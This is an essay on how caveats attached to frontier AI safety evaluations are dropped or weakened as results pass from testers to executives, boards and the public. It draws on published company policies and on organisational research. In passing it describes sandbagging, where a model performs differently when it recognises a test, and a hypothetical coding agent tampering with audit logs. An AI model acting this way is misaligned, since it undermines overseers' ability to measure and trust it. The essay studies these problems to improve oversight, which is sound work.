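# How caveats on AI safety evaluations are lost on the way to decision-makers, and how to keep them

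## Evaluation results, their caveats and who receives them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities and tendencies that could lead to severe harm, both before release and, increasingly, during training. Specialists write up the results, executives use the write-up to decide whether to release a model, and directors, regulators and the public often read something shorter. Every result starts out with caveats, which are qualifications that limit what readers can conclude from it, such as a small sample or a weak attempt to draw out the model's ability. The result then passes from the tester to the final reader through a series of people and documents, called the reporting chain, and a caveat can be lost at any point along it.

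In an invented example, a company gives a new model 20 tasks, each asking for a written plan for one step in growing a dangerous virus, and biologists grade the plans. The company decided beforehand that 10 passes would be its warning threshold. The model passes 7. The tester notes that the model had one attempt at each task, with one style of prompt, that nobody carried out the plans, and that nobody tested help with chemical weapons. The tester also notes that the model remarked in two transcripts that this looked like an exam, and that the company has since trained it for three more weeks. Several documents later, a director reads, "Testing found the model to be below our threshold for chemical and biological weapons." The sentence is accurate under the company's rules, but the director cannot tell from it how easily the model could have reached the threshold.

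The virus test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. For example, evaluators might have the model work as a coding agent with access to the audit logs, then count how often it tampers with them.

The scores matter because companies tie consequences to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological and chemical threshold when it can give a novice with basic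 technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. The formal judgement of whether a model has passed a threshold, called a risk determination, is a yes or a no, even though the evidence for it is a matter of degree.

### Six kinds of caveat

Sampling error is the most familiar caveat. Seven passes in 20 tasks is a rate of 35 percent, but another 20 similar tasks would probably have given a different score. The standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 59 percent, so the true pass rate could be above the company's threshold of 50 percent. With 70 passes in 200 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 28 to 42 percent, and chance alone would no longer be a good reason to doubt that the true rate is below the threshold. Both intervals assume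 that the tasks are independent. Twenty variations on three problems provide much less information than twenty separate problems, and the score alone doesn't show which were used.

The effect of weak elicitation is harder to quantify. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and further training, to get a model to show its full ability. When that effort is weak, the score understates what a determined user could get. The tester in the invented example allowed one attempt per task. If a model succeeds on 35 percent of attempts, and attempts are independent, then five attempts will include at least one success 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, and the user still has to recognise the good answer, so the true gain would be smaller, but it could still lift the model above a 50 percent threshold.

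In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its page of safety policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It named best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before it answers). The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. OpenAI holds that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because prompting methods and supporting software keep improving after the test.

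The link between the test and the harm is also doubtful. A written plan for growing a virus is a proxy for growing one, and it can mislead in both directions. A model that writes excellent plans may be of little use to someone with no laboratory skill, while a model that writes mediocre ones may be very good at working out why a culture died. OpenAI's routine tests are automated and measure proxies for its thresholds, and the company can follow them with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also warns that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass on them does not establish that it has. A reader who sees only a pass rate can't tell which of these tests produced it.

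Gaps in coverage are things that nobody tested. OpenAI acknowledges that people without access to classified work cannot fully study nuclear weapons development, and that its approach to assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. A footnote to the *Preparedness Framework* describes a less obvious gap. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole "Biological and Chemical" category. A reader who sees a determination for that category could reasonably assume that the company had tested both areas equally thoroughly.

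Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The problem is most serious for alignment evaluations. Suppose that the coding agent never tampers with its logs in 500 runs, which puts the rate of tampering below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. In 60 of those runs, however, the model writes in its reasoning that the set-up looks artificial. The testers can discard those 60 runs, which raises the bound only to about 0.7 percent. But the model may have recognised some of the other 440 runs as tests without writing it down. The bound therefore describes behaviour in tests and may not hold for ordinary work, and running the same test another thousand times would not settle whether it does.

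Both companies treat this as a current concern. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and propensity to perform significantly differently in evaluations than under real conditions. It says it might respond by improving elicitation or by replacing the measured result with a conservative upper bound. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep making a strong argument that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it declines to guarantee this for a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

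Finally, the testers may have tested a different version from the one the company releases. OpenAI deliberately tries to measure ability on a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate variant. This tends to overstate the released model's risk, whereas testing an early copy of a model that is still in training tends to understate it. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a buffer so that results would stay valid while a model's scale increased by up to six times. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Changes made after testing can also mean that an existing report no longer applies. OpenAI gives the example of letting customers train a model further, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make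 up the trained model). For models that it compresses or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, though, OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

More runs of the same test reduce only the sampling error. A confidence interval can therefore mislead a board, because it is the only caveat that comes as a number and can look like a statement of the total uncertainty. The other five rest mostly on judgement, and someone has to write them out in words. They may also be growing in importance. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

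### Which documents reach which readers

Companies publish their procedures but hardly ever the memos and board papers those procedures produce. Outsiders therefore know the reporting chains at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only from the companies' own descriptions, and actual practice may well be messier.

At Anthropic, evaluation results reach decision-makers through the risk report, a periodic document that gives the company's overall assessment of the risk from its models. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, a report is due every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then collects internal feedback, which it wants focused on methodological weaknesses, analytical gaps and places that need more evidence. This comes close to asking reviewers to look for missing caveats. The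 company usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback as well. The report and all the feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's directors.

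Colleagues' feedback can reach the directors alongside the report, including an objection the drafters reject, such as that the virus tests were too easy on the model. How well this works depends on whether the directors see the feedback in its original wording or in a summary, and Anthropic does not specify which. It also does not list the outsiders' feedback, which the two executives receive, among the papers that go to the board.

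The directors normally get the package after the executives have approved the report, which limits what they can do with it. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. This process also applies only to risk reports, which the company does not publish with every new model. When a significantly more capable model comes out between reports, the company must publish an analysis of the risks. But apart from regular briefings for the trust, the policy sets out no comparable way for that analysis and its critics' comments to reach the board.

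OpenAI's chain has an extra stage. Staff compile the automated test results into a Capabilities Report, along with caveats ("any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results"). A companion Safeguards Report should include any notable limitations of its information. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders appointed by OpenAI's top leadership. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper investigation. It then sends recommendations, with its rationale and any applicable risks, to the CEO or the CEO's designee, who makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

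So the full report is guaranteed to reach the advisory group, but no one above it. The CEO can read it and the committee can demand it, but a director must first suspect that it contains something worth asking for. When OpenAI introduced the first version of the framework in December 2023, it said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that an advisory group would "review all reports and send them concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Version 2, of April 2025, has no such arrangement, and OpenAI describes the governance edits in its change log as a clarification. In a separate post on its safety and security practices, OpenAI committed to giving the full board periodic briefings, which are useful but necessarily condensed.

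| Reader | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Colleagues who comment on the draft risk report | Safety Advisory Group, with the full Capabilities and Safeguards Reports |
| Final decision-maker | Full risk report with internal and available external feedback | Recommendation, rationale and applicable risks |
| Board | Decision, full risk report and internal feedback, normally after approval | View of the process; reports on request |
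| Staff | Unredacted report for at least 200 employees; minimally redacted report for all with regular clearance | Summary of results and recommendation on request, within limits |
| Public | Redacted report that discloses the existence of each redaction | Results and reasoning, which the company may redact or summarise |

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for European and Californian purposes, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This is about the most useful form a caveat can take, because later readers can see from it what to watch for. The directors of the company's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes, but the framework does not specify whether they receive the full justification.

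Parts of this chain are changing. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute the division of work. It told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The change could help caveats survive or make them easier to lose. The people who write the assessments may now work more closely with the people who build the models and know their quirks. But, as TNW put it, no single team holds the whole picture, and a team that sees only the biological or only the cyber tests may find it harder to spot a weakness common to both, such as a model recognising that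 it is being tested.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Six weeks later, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten *Preparedness Framework* by early December 2026, so version 2 remains the best public guide to who receives what.

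Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to trace. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, 2026, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms and policies, an internal governance body must review and approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly. Google (2026) says that a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, and that senior managers sit with members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on a separate AGI Futures Council. Some directors therefore take part in the governance structure themselves, rather than only having a right to request papers. These descriptions don't make clear whether they see the safety case, a summary of it or only the decision. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework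 v3.1* calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Dropped, weakened or ignored

A caveat can fail in three ways, and a company has to prevent each one differently. First, somebody can leave it out of the next document, as in the sentence that the invented director read. Second, somebody can weaken it, for example by changing "One attempt per task, so the score probably understates the model's ability" to "as with all evaluations, these results have limitations". The new version is true and still looks like a caveat, but the reader can no longer tell from it which conclusion to doubt or whether the score is probably too high or too low. Third, the caveat can arrive intact but have no effect on the decision because the reader ignores it.

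Ignoring a caveat is different from overruling it. A director may read that the virus score is probably too low, decide that the planned safeguards would be adequate even for a model past the threshold, and vote for release. That director has considered the caveat and overruled it. Another director may skip the paragraph and vote the same way, and the minutes won't show the difference unless somebody recorded the reasons. Longer reports and fuller board packs can keep caveats from being dropped, but they don't stop readers from ignoring them and may make that more likely.

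Outsiders can see that a caveat was dropped or weakened only where both the earlier and the later document are public, which in practice means the last links of the chain. In one such case, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 17, TNW wrote that OpenAI had found that the model's capabilities reached the critical threshold. The next day, OpenAI was still writing of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded from further evaluations that the model met the threshold, but only on September 1. TNW's statement turned out to be right, but nobody had established it in mid-August. It overstated the evidence of danger, whereas the invented board paper understated it.

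Outsiders mostly can't see what happens further up the chain. They can read a system card, the public document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, but they can't compare it with the testers' notes. Marked redactions help a little, because a reader of an Anthropic risk report can tell that something is missing, though not whether it was a caveat. A summary doesn't show where something was left out. Outside reviewers with access to the unpublished material can see more, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four groups that have begun such work at the company.

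An ignored caveat is the hardest to detect because the evidence lies in someone's reasons for a decision. Anthropic's policy calls for a published explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and OpenAI's calls for the grounds of a deployment decision to be published. Published reasons may be tidier than the real ones, so a change in what a company does is better evidence that it heeded a caveat. For example, after finding that it could no longer comfortably rule out that its threshold for automated AI research had been reached, Anthropic committed to the extra work of writing a separate report on the risk of sabotage for each future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the external version of one for Opus 4.6. There is less evidence of how the elicitation gaps of 2024 affected decisions. Anthropic has stated that its internal Capability Report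 disclosed the gaps and that the company considered the risk low, but not which of the people who relied on that report took the gaps into account.

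## Why caveats drop out as reports are condensed

Caveats can disappear from a report even when everyone who handles it is honest and careful. Each writer in a reporting chain has to shorten a document by drawing conclusions from it and leaving out much of the evidence. Organisation theorists have written about this since the 1950s, and psychologists have run experiments on people who relay or shorten messages. None of the main studies took place inside an AI company, so applying their findings to evaluation results requires inference.

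### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) gave the name "uncertainty absorption" to drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The book grew out of the industrial firms of its time, but *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues) found that researchers still use its concepts.

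In the invented virus test, absorption begins before the tester writes anything. A biologist reads one of the model's plans, finds it good apart from one doubtful step, and fails it. Twenty such judgements become "7 out of 20". The tester has only the grades, so can't see how many of the 13 failures were close. The score then becomes "below the threshold", which becomes a recommendation to release the model. Each statement is shorter and more definite than the one before.

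Specialists usually absorb most of the uncertainty because they deal directly with the customers, the machines or the transcripts. March and Simon expected more of this to happen near the source when the data are complex and the organisation lacks good words for them. They argued that information is easier to communicate when it fits the organisation's established categories. Both problems look severe in AI evaluation, where the transcripts are long and technical and the vocabulary that testers share with executives consists largely of thresholds. That vocabulary covers "Below High" but not "The model might have done better if we had given it five attempts", so someone has to make a deliberate effort to include the caveat.

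People who receive a condensed report can rarely check it. A director who reads that a model is below the threshold can compare that statement with the last report and with other companies' findings. Neither comparison would reveal that the model had only one attempt at each task. Without the evidence, the director has to judge the source, in practice by asking whether the safety team is competent and whether it has a known bias. March and Simon thought that people who accept such a message at all mostly have to accept it as it stands.

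This gives the person who summarises power over which question the executives decide. If the head of testing writes "below the threshold", the executives will discuss when to release the model, but if the summary reads "7 out of 20, after weak elicitation, against a threshold of 10", they will probably discuss whether to test again. March and Simon observed that people use uncertainty absorption to gain influence, sometimes without being aware of it, and that people willing to assert things confidently have an advantage wherever colleagues think it rude to contradict a statement of fact.

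They did not treat the practice as a defect to remove, though. No executive can read all the evidence. Reading the coding agent's 500 runs would take more than 80 hours at ten minutes each, and that is one test of many. The executive would probably also draw worse conclusions from the transcripts than the tester did. Organisations also need official estimates to coordinate. The people preparing safeguards and those planning the release have to work from the same view of what the model can do, even if they all know it may be wrong.

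So a company can't avoid uncertainty absorption entirely. It can only influence how much happens at each step and whether a later reader can undo it. March and Simon's account is less helpful for understanding how the losses add up over several steps, or whether they tend to make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### How losses accumulate

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) modeled how losses accumulate between levels of management, to explain why firms do not grow without limit. The model assumes that every manager directs the same number of subordinates, *s*, and that only a fraction α of what a superior intends gets done one level down, because information and instructions both lose accuracy between levels. A firm with *n* levels then has *s*^(*n*−1) workers at the bottom, whose useful output is proportional to (α*s*)^(*n*−1).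 If α is 0.9 and each manager directs five people, a firm with five levels has 625 workers who do the work that 410 would do under perfect control. A firm with six levels has 3,125 workers who do the work of about 1,845. The useful share falls from 66 to 59 percent, and at some size another level costs more than it brings in.

The same multiplication applies to caveats. Suppose a result goes from the tester's notes to an evaluation report, then to an advisory group's recommendation, a paper for the chief executive and finally a briefing for the board. OpenAI's published procedure could produce a chain of about this length, with four handovers. If a caveat has a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover, it reaches the board 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the result starts with five caveats, all five reach the board only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). For all five to arrive nine times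 out of ten, each would need a 99.5 percent chance of surviving every handover, a very high standard for busy people writing summaries.

The board would still see at least one of the five caveats in more than 99 percent of cases, and about three on average. A briefing that has lost two caveats looks much like a complete one, because it has an accurate paragraph on limitations. The directors have no obvious reason to ask whether anything is missing.

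The 90 percent figure is only an illustration. AI companies do not appear to have published any measurements of how many caveats survive. The calculation also assumes that handovers and caveats are independent, but real ones are not. Caveats are often kept or cut together. If the tester puts all five in one paragraph and each later writer either keeps or cuts the whole paragraph, all five arrive 66 percent of the time and none arrive otherwise. Survival rates also differ between companies and teams. Suppose half of all reporting chains are careful, with 99 percent survival at each handover, and the other half are careless, with 81 percent. The average is still 90 percent, but all five caveats now arrive in 42 percent of cases. Nearly all of those cases come from careful chains, since a careless chain delivers all five less than 2 percent of the time. A single average for the whole industry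 would therefore be a poor guide to any one company.

The writers in a chain also resemble each other. They may have the same page limit and release date, so a caveat that looks dispensable to one will probably look dispensable to the next. But a caveat that has survived two cuts may be one that people find important or easy to repeat, so it is more likely to survive a third. A later reader can also sometimes restore a caveat that an earlier one removed. If the directors also have the original report and notice each missing caveat half the time, their chance of ending up with all five rises from 12 percent to 39 percent.

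Supervision can change the survival rate. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that the effect of loss of control on a firm's size depends on how superiors monitor their staff. The number of levels in the hierarchy may limit the firm's size if employees know when their work is being checked, but not if they can't tell. Their model concerns effort at work, not reports, but the reasoning carries over fairly naturally. Someone who knows that a colleague may compare any paragraph of a summary with its source has a reason to take care over every paragraph.

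These calculations assume that a caveat is either present or absent, so a count of surviving caveats would include weakened ones. The calculations also assume that the tester wrote the caveat down.

### Distance from the work

People in the middle of a reporting chain may not notice missing caveats. One possible reason is the "certainty trough", which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The people who produce technical knowledge see its weaknesses at first hand and are fairly uncertain about it. People far away, who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology, are very uncertain. Those in between, who are loyal to the programme and use its results without producing them, are the least uncertain. They form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

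At an AI company, the testers would be on the near side of the trough and outside critics on the far side. Product managers and executives would be at the bottom, along with directors who trust the company. If that is right, the people who write and read the most condensed versions are also the least likely to ask for the missing caveats. But the trough is a sketch based on history and interviews, with no measured scale on either axis. Nobody seems to have measured anything like it at an AI company.

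In a 2005 study of climate modellers, Myanna Lahsen challenged the implication of MacKenzie's curve that producers are the best judges of how accurate their work is. She found that modellers could become attached to their simulations, on which their careers and funding partly depended, and that some atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations were more critical of the models than the people who built them. It was also hard to tell producers from users, because a climate model combines parts from many groups. Someone who builds the ocean component, for example, is a user of the cloud component.

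AI evaluations have a similar division of labour. One group may write the biology tasks while another runs the model and a third sets the threshold, and each relies on work it cannot fully judge. The person who designed the virus test may also trust it more than they should. In that case the most serious caveat never enters the tester's notes, so even the most faithful reporting chain can't pass it on. MacKenzie's account suggests asking the people closest to the work what they doubt, and Lahsen's suggests also asking competent people who have no stake in the test. A company can do both, and if it asks only its testers, it will miss any problems they don't see.

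Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation can keep its own members from knowing things without anyone deciding to hide them. Specialists work in separate units and use language that other units only half understand. Rules about what to report, and in what format, filter what moves upwards. A large volume of paperwork can hide a problem as well as a short summary can, because few readers have the time or the knowledge to recognise the warning in it. The survival arithmetic leaves out cases where a caveat is passed on but not understood. A sentence such as "best-of-N was not applied" may reach the board word for word, but a director who doesn't know that the technique can raise a score considerably won't realise that the reported score might have been much higher with it.

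### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In the accounts so far, people lose information through limited time, misplaced trust or the way their organisation divides up work. Psychologists have studied a simpler mechanism, which is that people dislike delivering bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Participants in their experiment learned that someone had telephoned with news for another participant and had the chance to pass this on. They were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad. Rosen and Tesser wanted to show that the unpleasantness of the news was enough to make people withhold it. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed the experiment to exclude other influences, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for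 the messenger.

People seem reluctant to pass on bad news even when they don't meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Except in Madrid, finders sent on fewer of the cards with unfavourable messages than of those with favourable ones when the message was important, but not when it was trivial.

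People may keep quiet about bad news to protect themselves or to spare the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, compared good and bad news delivered face to face, by text message and by email. Participants were more reluctant to deliver bad news in all three channels, and the pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern about how they themselves would look. So a tester might soften a caveat out of sympathy for colleagues who have worked for months towards a release, and protecting testers from retaliation would do little to prevent that.

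In three laboratory experiments reported in 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts found that what people passed on also depended on whether the recipient was a superior, a peer or a subordinate, and on how much they trusted the recipient. Senders who distrusted a superior held back more of the information that reflected badly on themselves. Laboratory participants have no promotion or working relationship at stake, so the experiments show that rank and trust can cause filtering, but not how much of it occurs in a company.

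Field evidence is scarcer. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested two opposing predictions. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz had argued in 1986 that middle managers should pass more proposals upwards when they have more superiors, since someone else will catch the bad ones. Organisational psychologists expected the opposite, because managers under a steep hierarchy may fear criticism or feel they have no control over what happens next.

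The study used 9,765 ideas, usually about 50 words long, that employees of a large European consumer goods company had submitted to an online scheme. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it was relevant to the wider business, only locally or not at all. Managers sent ideas relevant to the wider business to a superior and dropped irrelevant ones without further review. Managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up, even after the researchers allowed for unit size and indicators of idea quality. The steepness of the hierarchy had no visible effect on the same managers' decisions about local use, which didn't involve a superior.

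In a follow-up experiment, Reitzig and Maciejovsky tried to separate the two psychological explanations. Participants passed far fewer ideas up the hierarchy when they believed they had little control over the outcome. Fear of negative feedback played a minor role. If the same holds for caveats, a tester may leave one out mainly because it never seems to change anything. But the field study covered one company with three main business units, so there were very few hierarchies to compare, and an idea for a new packaging adhesive is very different from a warning about a dangerous model.

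### Telling honest compression from self-interest

Lost caveats look much the same in a board paper whether the writer was short of space or wanted the model released, but the two causes should leave different patterns across many documents. Some caveats suggest that a model is more dangerous than its score implies, such as the virus test allowing only one attempt at each task. Others suggest that it is less dangerous. For example, the company may have tested a version that almost never refuses requests, while the released version will refuse more often. If writers are only short of space, they should drop both kinds, whereas those who want the model released should mainly drop caveats that make it look more dangerous.

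Suppose an evaluation report contains five reassuring caveats and five worrying ones, and the summary has room for four. If the writer chose at random, all four would be reassuring in only about 2 percent of summaries (5 of the 210 possible selections), and at least three would be reassuring in 26 percent. A single summary with three reassuring caveats and one worrying one is therefore weak evidence that the writer favored reassuring caveats, but the same imbalance across many summaries would be hard to attribute to chance.

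An honest and skilful writer keeps the caveats that could change the decision, rather than a random selection. If the model scored below the threshold, those are mostly the caveats suggesting that the true figure is higher, so a good summary of the virus test would contain more bad news than good. A summary that loses good and bad news equally is therefore a poor one. If the model had scored above the threshold, the caveats suggesting that the score is too high would matter more.

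Self-interest does not always favour release either. A safety team that wants more time or staff has a reason to keep alarming caveats, and a company might welcome the publicity of having a model too powerful to release. The sign of self-interest is that writers drop the caveats that work against their interests, and drop different ones when those interests change. An imbalance in which caveats are dropped isn't enough, because writers with nothing to gain can produce one too.

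In *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain* (Manis, Cornell and Moore, 1974), female college students summarised a speech about legalising marijuana for a discussion partner who seemed either to favour legalisation or to oppose it. Judges who knew nothing of the set-up then read the summaries, and thought the ones written for supporters came from a speech more favourable to legalisation than the ones written for opponents. The difference grew clearer as more time passed between hearing the speech and writing the summary. The students had no obvious material stake, but seem to have adjusted the content to suit the reader. An analyst writing for an executive known to be impatient for release could do the same in good faith, particularly when working from memory.

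### Experiments on retelling and summarising

The closest experimental parallel to a reporting chain is a diffusion chain, in which one person tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. Frederic Bartlett made the method famous in 1932, when British participants gradually reshaped a Native American story to fit their own culture. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used the method to study how people pass on information about a risk. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it for as long as they liked with the second person, who then talked to the third. The chains averaged about ten people, and the researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the recorded conversations.

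Most of the content disappeared. In a chain that the researchers described as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. People in the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20 percent per handover. At that rate, 41 percent of the information would survive four handovers, and the chance of five given pieces all surviving would be about 1 percent. The researchers found no significant difference in the rate of loss between categories of information, such as reported side effects and personal anecdotes.

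The chains also came to discuss increasingly different things. At the first position, on average 53 percent of what one chain discussed was missing from another, and by the tenth, 87 percent was. One group ended up discussing breast-feeding and another Greenpeace protests. Two directors at a company who hear about the same evaluation through different colleagues might likewise worry about different things, without either knowing its main limitation.

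People passed on the overall verdict more reliably than the facts. They tended to become more worried when their partner's account of triclosan was more negative than their own earlier attitude to chemicals would suggest, and less worried when it was more positive. They then adjusted the message towards their own view before passing it on. This resembles uncertainty absorption without a formal hierarchy, because listeners adopted a judgement but lost most of the information they would have needed to check it.

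Moussaïd and colleagues studied lay people who spoke from memory and were paid a flat 15 euros. The loss rates they found should not be applied directly to professionals who write reports with the source open. Written records presumably slow the loss a good deal, but writers still have to choose what to keep, and research on medical journals shows what can happen when experts make that choice in writing.

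In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 reports of randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They looked for "spin", meaning reporting that, whatever the motive, presents the treatment as beneficial despite the main result or distracts the reader from that result. They found it in 18 percent of the titles and 58 percent of the abstracts' conclusions. MDedge reported that Samuel Jellison and coauthors later found spin in about half of the abstracts they checked from psychiatry and psychology trials with non-significant main results.

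Boutron and colleagues also found spin in the conclusions of 50 percent of the full articles, compared with 58 percent of the abstracts. If shortening were the main cause, that gap should be much wider. Many authors had apparently settled on a favourable reading before they condensed anything. The results also don't show whether the spin came from honest compression or self-interest. The study covered only trials that had failed to show a clear benefit on their main measure, and it counted only errors in the treatment's favour as spin, so it would have missed abstracts that made a treatment look worse than the evidence warranted.

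In a follow-up experiment, Boutron and colleagues tested whether the wording affects readers. They took published abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, prepared a second version of each without it, and randomly assigned 150 clinicians to each kind of abstract. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reported that clinicians who read spin rated the treatment as more beneficial. The difference was about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The clinicians had written, run or reviewed trials themselves, so expertise did not fully protect them. It may have helped a little, since those who read spin also rated the trials as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. The experiment measured ratings, not treatment decisions, and a director who has no full article to turn to may be worse off.

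### When retelling makes things sound worse

The messages in the triclosan chains grew shorter and more alarming as people passed them on, whereas the medical studies and most of the work on bad news suggest that reports grow rosier. Positive and negative statements both became rarer, but the positive ones disappeared faster. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, about 24 percent of the negative statements remained at the tenth position in the chain, compared with 11 percent of the positive ones.

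However, participants who saw triclosan as more dangerous after the conversation were more likely to have strengthened the negative side when they passed the message on, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. The correlation was weak, at 0.25. When the researchers simulated longer chains of people who started with similar views, the message drifted towards those views, even if it had originally supported the other side. The participants in the real experiment were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which may be why the message became more alarming as they passed it on.

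Experiments with networks of players who faced a possible disaster produced a different result. Players could signal to their neighbours that all was safe or that there was danger. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, from 2020, safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. A 2022 experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, repeated the game over several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings reached more in later rounds, apparently because the players had learned from experience. An AI company that has never had a serious accident is in some ways like the players in the first round, so their later improvement is only limited reassurance.

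These games used ready-made signals that nobody had to condense, while the triclosan chains used open conversation, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they make it unsafe to assume that lost caveats always make a model look safer. What people in the chain already believe seems to matter a great deal. Staff who have spent a year building a model and expect it to be safe might drop the worrying caveats, while journalists and campaigners who expect danger might drop the reassuring ones. The same evaluation could then reach the board in a milder form and the public in a more frightening one. An August 2026 press report treated OpenAI's preliminary evidence about its Astra model as an established finding, which fits the prediction about the public. But this is a single case, and the board papers that could confirm the prediction about boards are not public.

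## How the caveats on Iraq's weapons were lost

No AI company has published its board papers, but the United States and Britain have published many of the documents behind their intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. In 2002 both governments told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. They invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical ones and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Official inquiries obtained the secret assessments and compared them with what the governments had published, so outsiders can follow a claim from one document to the next and see where it lost its caveats.

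The main American document was the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. Senators began asking for it on September 9, during the debate about military action. The agencies put it together largely from earlier papers and approved it on October 1. It was 90 pages long, almost twice the average length, and had a summary called the Key Judgments. On October 4 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, published a declassified version of those judgments in a White Paper, which was the only one of the two documents the public could read.

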